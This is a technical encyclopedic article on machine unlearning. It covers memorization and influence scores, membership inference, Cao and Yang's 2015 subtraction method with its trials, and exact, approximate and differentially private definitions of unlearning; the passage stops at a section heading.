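# Machine unlearning: deliberate removal of training data, and how it differs from failure to learn

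## Training, learning and the influence of data

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influences it. Most of the early work responded to privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, but deleting those records does not change a model already trained on them. Copyright disputes and worries about dangerous knowledge have since become further reasons for unlearning.

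After unlearning, a model may fail on a question it used to answer. A model that never learned the answer also fails, and their outputs can look alike. Telling the two apart requires some understanding of how training changes a model and how much any one piece of data contributes.

### How training works

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*, most of which are *weights*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. Before training, the weights are random and the network's outputs are useless.

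The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are. For a classifier, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. For a photo of a cat, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives "cat" a probability of 0.1.

Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The training program moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

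$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w L$$

$w$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small constant. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so the program uses a small random batch. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) give a typical batch size of 32 examples in *Machine Unlearning*. One full pass through the data is an *epoch*.

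The starting weights and the order of the batches are random. A *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, controls both. Two training runs on the same data with different seeds produce somewhat different weights. A dataset and a training procedure therefore determine a probability distribution over models, which matters for any claim that two models are "the same".

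Developers train large language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge, general body of text. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the resulting parameters on a smaller, chosen dataset. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international scientific report of that name, capability gains increasingly come from refinement after the initial training. Data that someone later wants removed may have entered at any stage, and all subsequent training builds on it.

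### Why a model has no row to delete

A database stores each record separately, so deleting one row leaves the others unchanged. In a model, however, there is no clean way to find and delete one specific piece of information in the parameters, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

When a program trains on a batch of 32 photos, it averages their gradients and uses the result to update the parameters. Each photo's gradient generally has nonzero entries throughout the network, so a single photo changes a great many parameters at once. The next batch's gradient depends on those changed parameters, and by the end of training, thousands of later steps have each depended slightly on that photo. Subtracting the photo's original contribution would leave its effects on those later steps in place.

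Bourtoule and colleagues describe two further obstacles. First, they know of no efficient way to measure how a single example changed a deep network's parameters. Second, many different settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well, so one cannot tell from the final weights which examples produced them. Short of retraining, the way to undo an example's influence is to restore a copy of the parameters saved before the model trained on it.

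How closely memorized data is entangled with a model's general abilities depends on the data. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small language models on simple children's stories, 100 of which they repeated 128 times. Trying to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the repeated stories damaged the models' general command of language. In a second setting, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories, and one of their two localization methods then removed the memorized material with little damage. They argue that models process ordinary text with mechanisms they also need for all other text, while random strings share few of these mechanisms. They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent does not reach the solution that keeps memorization separate from general ability. This makes deletion requests harder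 to fulfil, because they mostly concern ordinary text.

### Training is not the same as learning

Training lowers error on a finite dataset. Learning lowers error on the distribution from which the dataset came. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, rest their whole argument on this difference, which comes from statistical learning theory. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $n$ examples drawn from a distribution $P$, training reduces the first of these quantities, and learning means reducing the second:

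$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute the second directly. Researchers estimate it on a *test set*, examples from the same source that the training program never uses.

Training error and test error usually fall together, but training error can reach zero while test error stays high. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. A network of about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has over a million photos in 1,000 classes,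 a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

Training accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish a network that learned to recognize objects from one that could not have done so because it was trained on random labels. Regularization (restraining a model's complexity) is the usual remedy for overfitting, but it does not remove the problem. The ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with explicit regularizers switched on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that these networks are not a simple class of models, even though they generalize well when the labels are real.

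"Could not have learned" needs one qualification. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks pretrained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 photos then underwent fine-tuning on fresh photos. Under some conditions the pretraining helped. The labels taught nothing, but the photos themselves had structure and the networks picked some of it up. (Under other conditions it hurt.)

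### Measuring what one example contributes

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a formal score for how far a model's success on an example depends on having had that very example in training. Take an example $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Let $p_{\text{with}}$ be the probability that a model trained on the whole dataset predicts $y_i$ for $x_i$, and let $p_{\text{without}}$ be the same probability for a model trained in the same way on everything except that example. The *memorization score* is

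$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

Both probabilities are taken over the random seeds. The difference between them can be estimated by training many models with the example and many without it, counting how often each group predicts the given label, and subtracting one rate from the other.

In an invented example, a photo of a cat is mislabelled "chair". Models trained with the photo predict "chair" for it 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 5% of the time, so its score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. For a typical, correctly labelled cat photo, the rates might be 99% and 97%. Its score is only 0.02 because the other cat photos are nearly enough for models to learn to predict its label. Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

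The expected value of the score, averaged over a dataset, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 figures above, the average score would therefore be about 0.90 for the network trained on random labels and about 0.14 for the one trained on true labels.

Computing each example's memorization score directly from the definition would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead estimated the scores by training thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples scored 0.3 or more, a mixture of mislabelled photos and unusual but correctly labelled ones. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about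 2.6 for removing the same number at random, so at least some of the memorized examples were useful.

Feldman's theory had predicted this. Real data has a long tail of rare kinds, many of which appear only once in a dataset. A single odd example may represent a rare kind that will come up again or may be a one-off error. A training procedure cannot distinguish the two, so it has to memorize both to do well on the rare kinds. In Feldman's numerical illustration, with 50,000 examples and kinds whose frequencies follow a standard long-tailed law, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and a procedure that fails to fit them loses about 7 points of accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) used a loss-based version of the score and found high scores for rare digits across 100 models trained on random subsets.

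Feldman and Zhang also used these thousands of models to help show where in a network memorization happens. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer but the last, and retrained that layer on the random subsets. Only 38 examples had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the entire network. Most of the memorization was already in the earlier layers, so wiping the last layer would not remove it.

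A model can hold a text's content even when the text has a low influence score. If a dataset contains several near-copies of a text, removing one changes little because the model still learns the same content from the others, so each copy scores low. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found this in a small language model, where texts with near-copies had low scores but were nearly extractable.

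An example can also change predictions for other examples. The *cross-influence* of example $i$ on example $j$ is the same subtraction applied to the probabilities of predicting $y_j$ for $x_j$. It measures how much likelier models are to get $j$ right because $i$ was in training. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet in which a memorized training photo had a strong cross-influence on a test photo. When they removed the training photos in such pairs from CIFAR-100, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, but accuracy on the test photos in those pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photos from the same session.

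Such strong effects are exceptional. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured close to zero influence from any single training text on most of the texts in its validation set. Small effects can still add up, so although removing one typical cat photo from the training data barely affects a model, removing all of them makes it considerably worse at recognizing cats.

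### Forget sets and membership inference

Unlearning starts by dividing the training data into a *forget set*, the examples whose influence is to be removed, and a *retain set*, which is everything else. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "unlearning" for cases with a precisely specified forget set, where success means that the resulting model resembles one trained on the retain set alone. Triantafillou and colleagues call that task "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set contains only samples. Here, "unlearning" has the first meaning, and the second task is called *concept removal*.

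In the invented example, if the forget set contains the mislabelled cat photo, successful unlearning should reduce predictions of "chair" from 95% to about 5%. If it contains the typical cat photo, the model should still predict "cat" about 97% of the time. A correct answer on forgotten data therefore doesn't by itself show that unlearning failed.

*Membership inference* means guessing whether a given example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) builds on the observation that models often behave differently on their training data than on new data. The attacker trains imitation models on known data, then trains a classifier to tell from their outputs whether an example was in their training sets. The simplest attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) guesses that examples with low loss were in the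 training set. It fails on typical examples, such as an ordinary picture of a cat, which have low loss even when the model hasn't trained on them. Stronger attacks train *reference models* with and without the example and check which group the target model resembles, which is close to measuring the example's memorization score.

Even strong membership inference attacks have limited success against language models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member; 0.5 is guessing. With one pass through the data, as is common in large training runs, the best AUC was 0.699. A second pass through half as much data raised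 one small model's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. They also found no correlation between success at membership inference and at extracting training text. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an example has left no trace.

### Five histories behind one wrong answer

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong birthplace for a minor novelist. We can't tell why from the answer alone. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model's failure to produce an answer does not show that the knowledge is gone, and Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in its outputs. There are five possible explanations, including the ways the information may never have entered the model.

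| History | Term | Was the data in training? | What do the parameters hold now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, then removed on purpose | Unlearning | Yes | If removal worked, only what the retain set teaches |
| Learned, then lost by accident | Accidental forgetting | Yes | Possibly traces |
| Learned, then hidden | Suppression | Yes | The information itself |
| In training but never learned | Failure to learn | Yes | Less than the data could have taught |
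| Kept out of training | Withheld data | No | Only what other data teaches |

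## Cao and Yang's 2015 proposal

The name "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University, presented *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* at a security conference. They started with a broader goal, a "forgetting system" that would delete a piece of data together with everything computed from it. They called this trail of computations and derived data its *lineage*. A film site, for example, uses people's ratings to work out which films are similar, then uses those similarities to predict further ratings. Both the similarities and the predictions belong to the lineage of each rating. Unlearning is the part of forgetting that involves trained models.

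### Three reasons to forget

One reason was privacy, because other researchers had shown that trained systems leak personal data. An attacker could infer six purchases per user with 90% accuracy, for over a million users, by watching how recommendations changed on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site. Patients' genetic markers could be inferred with up to 75% accuracy from a model for setting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The law was also changing. The European Union's highest court recognized a "right to be forgotten" in 2014, and Google had removed 171,183 links by October of that year.

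Security was another reason for unlearning. Attackers can plant poisoned examples in training data. Some had added everyday words to spam that they knew a filter's operators were collecting, and the filter then classified 60% of legitimate emails as spam. Once operators find such examples, they need to remove the examples' effect on the model.

The last reason for making systems forget data was usability. A member of Cao and Yang's lab lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on it. The owner's phone kept showing news about the show even after the owner deleted the search from the history.

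These motives require different degrees of removal. Bourtoule and colleagues later pointed out that someone repairing a poisoned model only needs to recover the lost accuracy, which is a much weaker requirement than removing every influence of a person's data.

### Completeness and timeliness

Cao and Yang judged unlearning by two standards. *Completeness* is how closely the system after unlearning agrees with one retrained from scratch without the deleted data. *Timeliness* is how much faster unlearning is than retraining. They measured completeness as the share of test inputs on which the two systems make the same prediction. For $m$ test inputs, with $f_u$ as the unlearned system and $f_r$ as the retrained one, that is

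$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\,[f_u(x_j) = f_r(x_j)]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the predictions match and 0 if they differ.

Completeness measures how often the unlearned model's predictions match the retrained model's, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a retrained spam filter misclassifies 3 of 100 test emails. An unlearned filter that makes the same three mistakes is 100% complete, while one that classifies all 100 correctly is 97% complete. Unlearning therefore does not aim to produce wrong answers.

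The measure is not very informative when the deleted data had little effect on the model's predictions. If the deleted item is one typical cat photo, a model that had unlearned nothing would also score close to 100%. A high score is stronger evidence of unlearning when the deleted data was poisoned, because poisoned data visibly changes predictions.

Cao and Yang also argued that if two systems agree on every input, nobody could find traces of the deleted data even by inspecting the model. That doesn't follow, as a counterexample in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) shows. In a two-layer network whose second layer ignores some of the units in the first, those units can still hold features learned from the full dataset, even though wiping them wouldn't change any output.

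When training involves randomness, retraining can produce many different systems. Cao and Yang considered unlearning complete if the result was consistent with any one of them.

### Removal before 2015

Researchers already knew how to remove single examples from some kinds of model. The best-known case was the *support vector machine* (SVM), a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes with a wide margin on either side. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it. Each support vector has a coefficient that sets its weight, and all other examples have a coefficient of zero.

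Cauwenberghs and Poggio, in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (2000), gave an exact procedure for removing an example, and they already called it "unlearning". The procedure lowers the example's coefficient to zero in steps and adjusts the other coefficients so that the solution stays optimal for the remaining data throughout. If another example moves on to or off the margin, the procedure updates its records before continuing. An example whose coefficient is already zero can be removed without any adjustment.

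They wanted to estimate how well a classifier would do on new data, so they removed each training example in turn and checked whether the classifier still got it right. This took about as much computing as training once. Removing many examples one at a time is slow, and *Multiple Incremental Decremental Learning of Support Vector Machines* (2009) offered a faster way to remove them together.

Each of these methods worked for only one family of algorithms. Even in 2019, Ginart, Guan and colleagues counted only a handful of learning algorithms with known fast deletion in *Making AI Forget You*. These included linear models, SVMs and nearest-neighbour methods, which look up the stored examples most like a new one. All were deterministic, meaning that the same data always gives the same model. Cao and Yang wanted one method that would work for many algorithms and for every stage of a system,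 including the choice of which features of the data to use.

### Forgetting by subtraction

Their recipe puts a layer of stored totals between the data and the learner. It draws on *statistical query learning*, a theoretical model in which an algorithm never sees individual examples and may only ask for statistics about the whole dataset. In the simplest case, the algorithm fixes all its questions in advance. Each question is a function $g_k$ that turns an example $x_i$ with label $l_i$ into a number, and the answer is the sum over all examples:

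$$G_k = \sum_{i} g_k(x_i, l_i), \qquad \text{model} = \mathrm{Learn}(G_1, G_2, \dots, G_m)$$

The operator saves the sums along with the model. To forget example $x_p$, the operator computes its term in each sum, subtracts it, and runs the last step again:

$$\text{new model} = \mathrm{Learn}\big(G_1 - g_1(x_p, l_p),\; \dots,\; G_m - g_m(x_p, l_p)\big)$$

Retraining without $x_p$ would produce exactly the same sums and therefore the same model, so unlearning is complete. It is fast because the number of sums doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. But the operator needs the deleted example, or at least its terms, one last time to subtract it.

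*Naive Bayes*, a simple classifier that works by counting, shows this in numbers. To judge whether a file with a certain feature is malicious, it combines the share of malicious files in the training data with how common the feature is among malicious files and among all files:

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{feature}) = \frac{P(\text{malicious}) \times P(\text{feature} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{feature})}$$

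In an invented dataset of 100 files, 40 are malicious. The feature appears in 30 of the malicious files and 15 of the harmless ones. The operator now has to remove one malicious file that contains the feature.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 100 | 99 |
| Malicious files | 40 | 39 |
| Malicious files with the feature | 30 | 29 |
| All files with the feature | 45 | 44 |
| Malicious share | 40/100 = 0.400 | 39/99 ≈ 0.394 |
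| Feature's probability among malicious files | 30/40 = 0.750 | 29/39 ≈ 0.744 |
| Probability that a file with the feature is malicious | 30/45 ≈ 0.667 | 29/44 ≈ 0.659 |

Each count drops by one, and the probabilities are recalculated from the new counts. If the deleted malicious file had lacked the feature, the feature's probability among malicious files would have risen to 30/39. Cao and Yang's printed formula for the malicious share keeps the old total in the denominator, which would give 39/100 here, but retraining on the remaining files gives 39/99.

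Counts can also be used to choose features. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript that Cao and Yang studied, scores each candidate feature with a chi-squared test, which measures whether two things occur together more often than by chance. The score is calculated from only four counts: malicious and harmless files, each with and without the feature. After a deletion, the program updates the counts and scores the features again. A few features may drop out of the model and others may enter it, just as they would in retraining.

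### Learners that work in rounds

Many algorithms cannot fix their questions in advance, because the questions in each round depend on the answers from the round before. An example is *k-means*, which sorts data points into a chosen number of clusters. It starts with a guess at the clusters' centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. Then it moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats these steps until the centres stop moving. Each centre is a sum divided by a count, but removing a point changes the centres in the first round, and so may change which points belong to which cluster in all later rounds.

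Cao and Yang proposed resuming from the old solution instead of replaying the whole history. If a cluster holds the points 2, 4 and 9, its sum is 15, its count is 3 and its centre is 5. Forgetting the 9 leaves a sum of 6, a count of 2 and a centre of 3. The program then runs the usual rounds on the remaining data until the centres settle again. Cao and Yang expected a deletion to leave the old solution only slightly off, so that a few rounds would be enough.

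Unlearning is complete if the algorithm can reach only one final solution, as with an ordinary SVM, because resuming from the adjusted old solution and retraining must both end there. K-means can reach several final solutions, depending on its starting centres. For such algorithms, Cao and Yang counted unlearning as complete if the adjusted old solution is a state in which the algorithm could have started, because some retraining run would then start from that state and follow the same steps to the same result.

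Cao and Yang conceded that unlearning may be incomplete if the algorithm could never have started from the state where unlearning begins, fails to settle, or settles somewhere that retraining could not reach. They expected this to be rare, but the first problem often arises with k-means++, a popular version of k-means. It places its first centres on actual data points, and an average such as the 3 above is often not a data point.

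### Four trials

Cao and Yang tried the approach on four existing systems, adding 21 to 302 lines of code to each. The unlearning times are for deleting a single item.

| System | Retraining | Unlearning | Speedup | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit (film recommendations) | 4 min 56 s | 45 s | 6.57 times | 100% |
| Zozzle (malicious JavaScript) | 26 hours | 0.987 s | about 95,000 times | 100% |
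| Social-network spam filter | 30 min | 21.5 ms | about 84,000 times | 99.4% |
| PJScan (malicious PDF files) | 157 ms | 156 ms | none | 100% |

LensKit recommends films by computing the similarity between every pair of films from users' ratings. Cao and Yang rewrote the similarity formula in terms of stored sums. The LensKit times come from a dataset of 10 million ratings by 72,000 users. In theory, the speedup should grow in proportion to the number of users, but most users had rated few films, so retraining took less work than the theory assumes. On a dataset of 100,000 ratings, the speedup was 4.51. Cao and Yang deleted ten randomly chosen ratings from each dataset, one per run, and the recommendations always matched those of a retrained system. The underlying similarities differed by less than a millionth, because of rounding. This is stronger evidence than matching predictions alone,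 because it also covers the model's internal numbers. Unlearning also defeated an attack that infers a user's rating from changes in the similarities, since the differences the attacker relied on were now all zero.

For Zozzle, they used an independent reimplementation and over 140,000 malware samples from the Chinese technology company Huawei. They poisoned the training set by adding a tenth as many malicious files, which contained five made-up features. Zozzle then relied more on these features and less on real signs of malware, and its detection rate fell from 93.1% to 37.8%. Unlearning restored the original detection rate, features and probabilities. The speedup shrinks as more files are removed, however, because unlearning time grows with the number of files. At about a second each, removing an attack of this size (over 12,000 files) would take more than three hours, still much less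 than the 26 hours needed for retraining.

The spam filter is the exception to the method. It groups Facebook posts into clusters and then classifies them with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, but the type of tree it used could not remove examples. Cao and Yang therefore switched to a type that could learn from new examples as they arrived, and fed it the poisoned posts again with the opposite labels. This offsets the effect of the poisoned posts without removing them. Poisoning 1.75% of the data had cut the detection rate from 99.1% to 17.6%, and this treatment raised it to 98.5%. That may be good enough for an operator who wants a working filter, but on a test set of about 121,000 posts, 99.4% agreement means that the two systems classify some 700 posts differently.

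PJScan uses a *one-class SVM*, which draws a sphere around known malicious files and flags any new file that falls inside it. Unlearning was not measurably faster than retraining because Cao and Yang had only 65 files and trained on half of them, so the program spent nearly all its time starting up and shutting down in both cases. Unlearning one file did take only 2.4 rounds of learning on average, compared with 42 for retraining. Poisoning had lowered PJScan's detection rate from 81.5% to as little as 46.2%, and unlearning restored it to 81.5%. With so few files, an equal detection rate is weaker evidence of completeness than the checks on LensKit and Zozzle.

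Measuring completeness in every trial required training a model without the deleted data, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations* reports that Cao and Yang received a four-year, $1.2 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to continue the work. Their plans included statistical tests of whether unlearning had completely removed the unwanted data.

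### Limits and the case of gradient descent

Subtraction loses its speed advantage over retraining when the forget set is large. For Zozzle, retraining became faster once the files to forget exceeded 63% of the training data. Someone also has to identify the data first, which is easy for a user who regrets one search but hard for an operator looking for an unknown number of poisoned files.

Cao and Yang expected very few practical algorithms to fall outside the scheme, mainly because gradient descent solves many kinds of learning problem and uses a sum over training examples at each step. None of the six algorithms they tested was a neural network, so they had no direct evidence for the most important case.

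Ullah and Arora (2023), in *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning*, show how far subtraction goes. Training on $n$ examples starts from weights $w_1$ and computes the average gradient $\nabla L(w_1)$. If the program saved this average, it can take example $z_n$ out of the first step exactly:

$$\nabla L'(w_1) = \frac{n\,\nabla L(w_1) - \nabla \ell(w_1; z_n)}{n-1}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. The corrected step leads to new weights $w_2'$, but the program computed its next saved gradient at the old weights $w_2$. It therefore has to recompute every gradient from the second step on, which is the same as retraining.

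Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether gradient descent counts as statistical query learning. Bourtoule and colleagues state that no efficient statistical query algorithms exist for deep networks. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show that the answer depends on the batch size and on how coarsely the computer rounds the gradients. With large batches and coarse rounding, gradient descent can learn only what statistical queries can, but with small batches or fine rounding, it can imitate any algorithm that reads individual examples. If the program rounds to steps of 0.01, for instance, batches of up to 12 examples are small enough. The dispute matters less for unlearning than it may seem, because Ullah and Arora's difficulty arises even when every step is a plain sum.

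Cao and Yang had foreseen that difficulty, so they resumed from the old solution. But resuming can fail completely when a model has more weights than it needs to fit its data. Suppose a model with two weights predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. One training example has inputs (1, 0) and target 1, and another has inputs (0, 1) and target 5. Starting from weights of (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (1, 5). If the second example is deleted and training resumes, the model already fits the first example, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay at (1, 5), which still contain the deleted target, 5. Retraining from (0, 0) would give (1, 0).

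*SIFU* (2022) makes the same point for linear regression with more features than examples, where further training on the retained data never produces the retrained model. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) proves, in a simplified setting, that a model trained further on the retained data can stay accurate on the forget set too.

Large neural networks can also be in this position, since they often fit their training data perfectly. Block and colleagues tested this in practice with a small network. They trained it on points from a sine curve together with poisoned points at a height of 1.5, then continued gradient descent on the sine points alone. In the median run, the largest gap between the network's output and the curve was 3.38 after 10 passes, 1.85 after 100 and 1.58 after 1,000. Further training helped, presumably because the network had not fitted its data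 exactly, but it was slow. Their own method, which also looks for small weights that fit the retained data, reduced the gap to 0.84.

Resuming is safe when there is only one best solution, as in an ordinary SVM. It fails on the two-weight model because the loss has a valley with a flat floor, along which many settings of the weights are equally good. *PRUNE* (2025) attributes the failure of the summation approach on neural networks to their non-convex loss, which can have many separate valleys. Non-convexity cannot be the whole explanation, since the two-weight model's loss is convex and has only one valley.

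Under Cao and Yang's condition for random training, the failed removal in the two-weight model could count as complete. Programs commonly draw starting weights from a bell curve, which makes any setting possible. A retraining run could therefore start at (1, 5) and stay there, though this is unlikely. Ginart and colleagues closed this loophole by requiring unlearning to produce every possible model with the same probability as retraining does.

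## Unlearning defined by comparison with a retrained model

Ginart and colleagues required unlearning to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining does. This changed the comparison from one between two models to one between two probability distributions over models. Later definitions build on this approach.

### Equal distributions

The UK Biobank, a medical research database with half a million participants, emailed researchers to say that some participants had withdrawn their data. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the database.

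Write $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the training data and $S$ for the forget set, so that $D \setminus S$ is the retain set. A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, $A(D \setminus S)$, is the *retrained reference*. The removal procedure $U$ starts from the trained model $A(D)$ and may also use the data. *Exact unlearning* means that for every dataset and every forget set,

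$$U(A(D), S, D) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus S)$$

where the $d$ above the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution.

The two-weight model shows how this closes Cao and Yang's loophole. Retraining never moves the second weight from its starting value, because the remaining example's input for that weight is zero. If starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the second weight ends up between 4.9 and 5.1 about three times in ten million runs. Resumed training always leaves it at 5, the deleted target, so the distributions differ and the removal fails.

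Retraining from scratch always satisfies the definition, so Ginart and colleagues treated exact unlearning as a question of how much computation it requires. They also distinguished it from privacy. A program that publishes its whole dataset can delete a record exactly by publishing the dataset without it, but it protects nobody's privacy.

The definition compares how often two procedures produce each model. Any single model could have come from either, which is partly why parameters alone cannot prove unlearning.

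### Allowing a small difference

Exact equality is hard to achieve for large models. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, worked with a looser version that Ginart and colleagues had suggested. Let $M_u$ be the unlearned model and $M_r$ the retrained reference, both random. *(ε, δ)-unlearning* requires that for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M_u \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_r \in R] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[M_r \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_u \in R] + \delta$$

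ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ adds a small fixed allowance. When both are zero, unlearning is exact. *Approximate unlearning* covers any procedure that takes less computation than retraining and is meant to come close to the retrained model, whether or not anyone has proved such a bound for it.

Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001, and retraining produces a model in some set 1% of the time. Since $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.105, the left-hand inequality allows unlearning to produce a model in that set at most 1.105 × 1% + 0.1% ≈ 1.21% of the time. The right-hand inequality requires at least (1% − 0.1%) / 1.105 ≈ 0.81%. Someone who sees a model from this set learns very little about whether the operator used retraining or unlearning. With ε = 1, the permitted range would be much wider, from about 0.33% to 2.82%.

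The allowance δ matters most for outcomes that retraining almost never produces. The resumed two-weight model lands between 4.9 and 5.1 every time, but these settings would allow that only about 0.1% of the time. Even so, a δ of 0.001 is generous. A procedure that retrains from scratch 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise returns the old model unchanged, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. An operator with a million separate requests could then ignore about a thousand of them.

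The definition also depends on what counts as the model. Neel and colleagues distinguish the model that an operator publishes from everything the operator stores. Some of their algorithms publish a model with random noise added but keep a noiseless copy for the next update. The published model meets the definition, but the stored copy might not. They call unlearning "perfect" if the stored state meets it too. Yoon and colleagues also accept other measures of distance, including ones based on a model's behaviour instead of its parameters, as long as the comparison is with retraining.

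None of these versions limits what an observer can learn by comparing the models from before and after a deletion. Neel and colleagues point to an attack that uses this comparison to work out whose data the operator removed. Someone who saw only the later model could learn less.

### Correct answers after unlearning

An unlearned model should still recognize a typical cat photo from the forget set, because the retrained reference does. Triantafillou and colleagues work out what unlearning does to forget sets with different kinds of influence:

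| Influence on predictions for the forget set | Influence on predictions for other examples | Result of unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model stays as it was |
| High | Low | The model fails on the forget set only |
| High | High | The model fails on the forget set and gets worse elsewhere |

They conclude that if a forget set contains only examples with very low memorization scores, the operator can leave the model unchanged. This is true only if the examples also have little influence as a group. If the forget set contains all ten copies of a poem, each copy has a low score, but a model retrained without any of them would not have learned the poem.

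### Differential privacy

The inequalities above come from *differential privacy*, a standard for limiting what the output of a computation can reveal about any one person's record. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set $R$ of models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in R] + \delta$$

Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training.

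Let $D'$ be $D$ without the record that someone wants deleted. The model trained on $D$ already has nearly the same distribution as a model retrained on $D'$, so a removal procedure that does nothing satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning for that record. To achieve this, the operator had to limit the influence of every record during training, including records that nobody will ever ask to delete.

The guarantee weakens as deletion requests accumulate. In the simplest case, where δ is zero, the standard bound for $k$ records replaces ε with $k$ε. If ε is 0.1, the probabilities can differ by a factor of about 2.7 after ten deletions and about 22,000 after a hundred, which guarantees almost nothing. Sekhari and colleagues introduced the term *deletion capacity* for the number of examples that an operator can delete while the model stays acceptably accurate. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022)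 restates their theorem that returning the model unchanged works for up to a certain number of deletions, and argues that methods that use the deleted examples could do better. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds on what differentially private training can achieve.

### Requests that depend on the model

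Ginart and colleagues assumed that people choose which records to delete without looking at the trained model. In practice, a person may ask for deletion because of something the model revealed. Some unlearning methods exactly match the distribution of retrained models when requests don't depend on the trained model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) gives sequences of dependent requests after which these methods produce models distributed very differently from retrained ones.

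*Forget Unlearning* (2022) goes further and calls the comparison with retraining fundamentally flawed as a measure of privacy in this situation. Suppose ten of Anna's colleagues agree to withdraw their records from a clinic's data if the clinic's published model reveals that she has diabetes. It does, so they withdraw them. Anna then asks for her own record to be deleted, and the clinic retrains from scratch on what is left. This meets the definition of unlearning, but Anna's diagnosis can still leak because the absence of her colleagues' records carries information about it.

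The paper proposes comparing the unlearned model with something independent of the deleted record, instead of with a retrained model. It also argues that when requests can depend on earlier models, protecting deleted records requires protecting the records still in the dataset. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* uses differential privacy to convert methods that are safe for independent requests into methods that are safe for dependent ones.

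### Removal without the retained data

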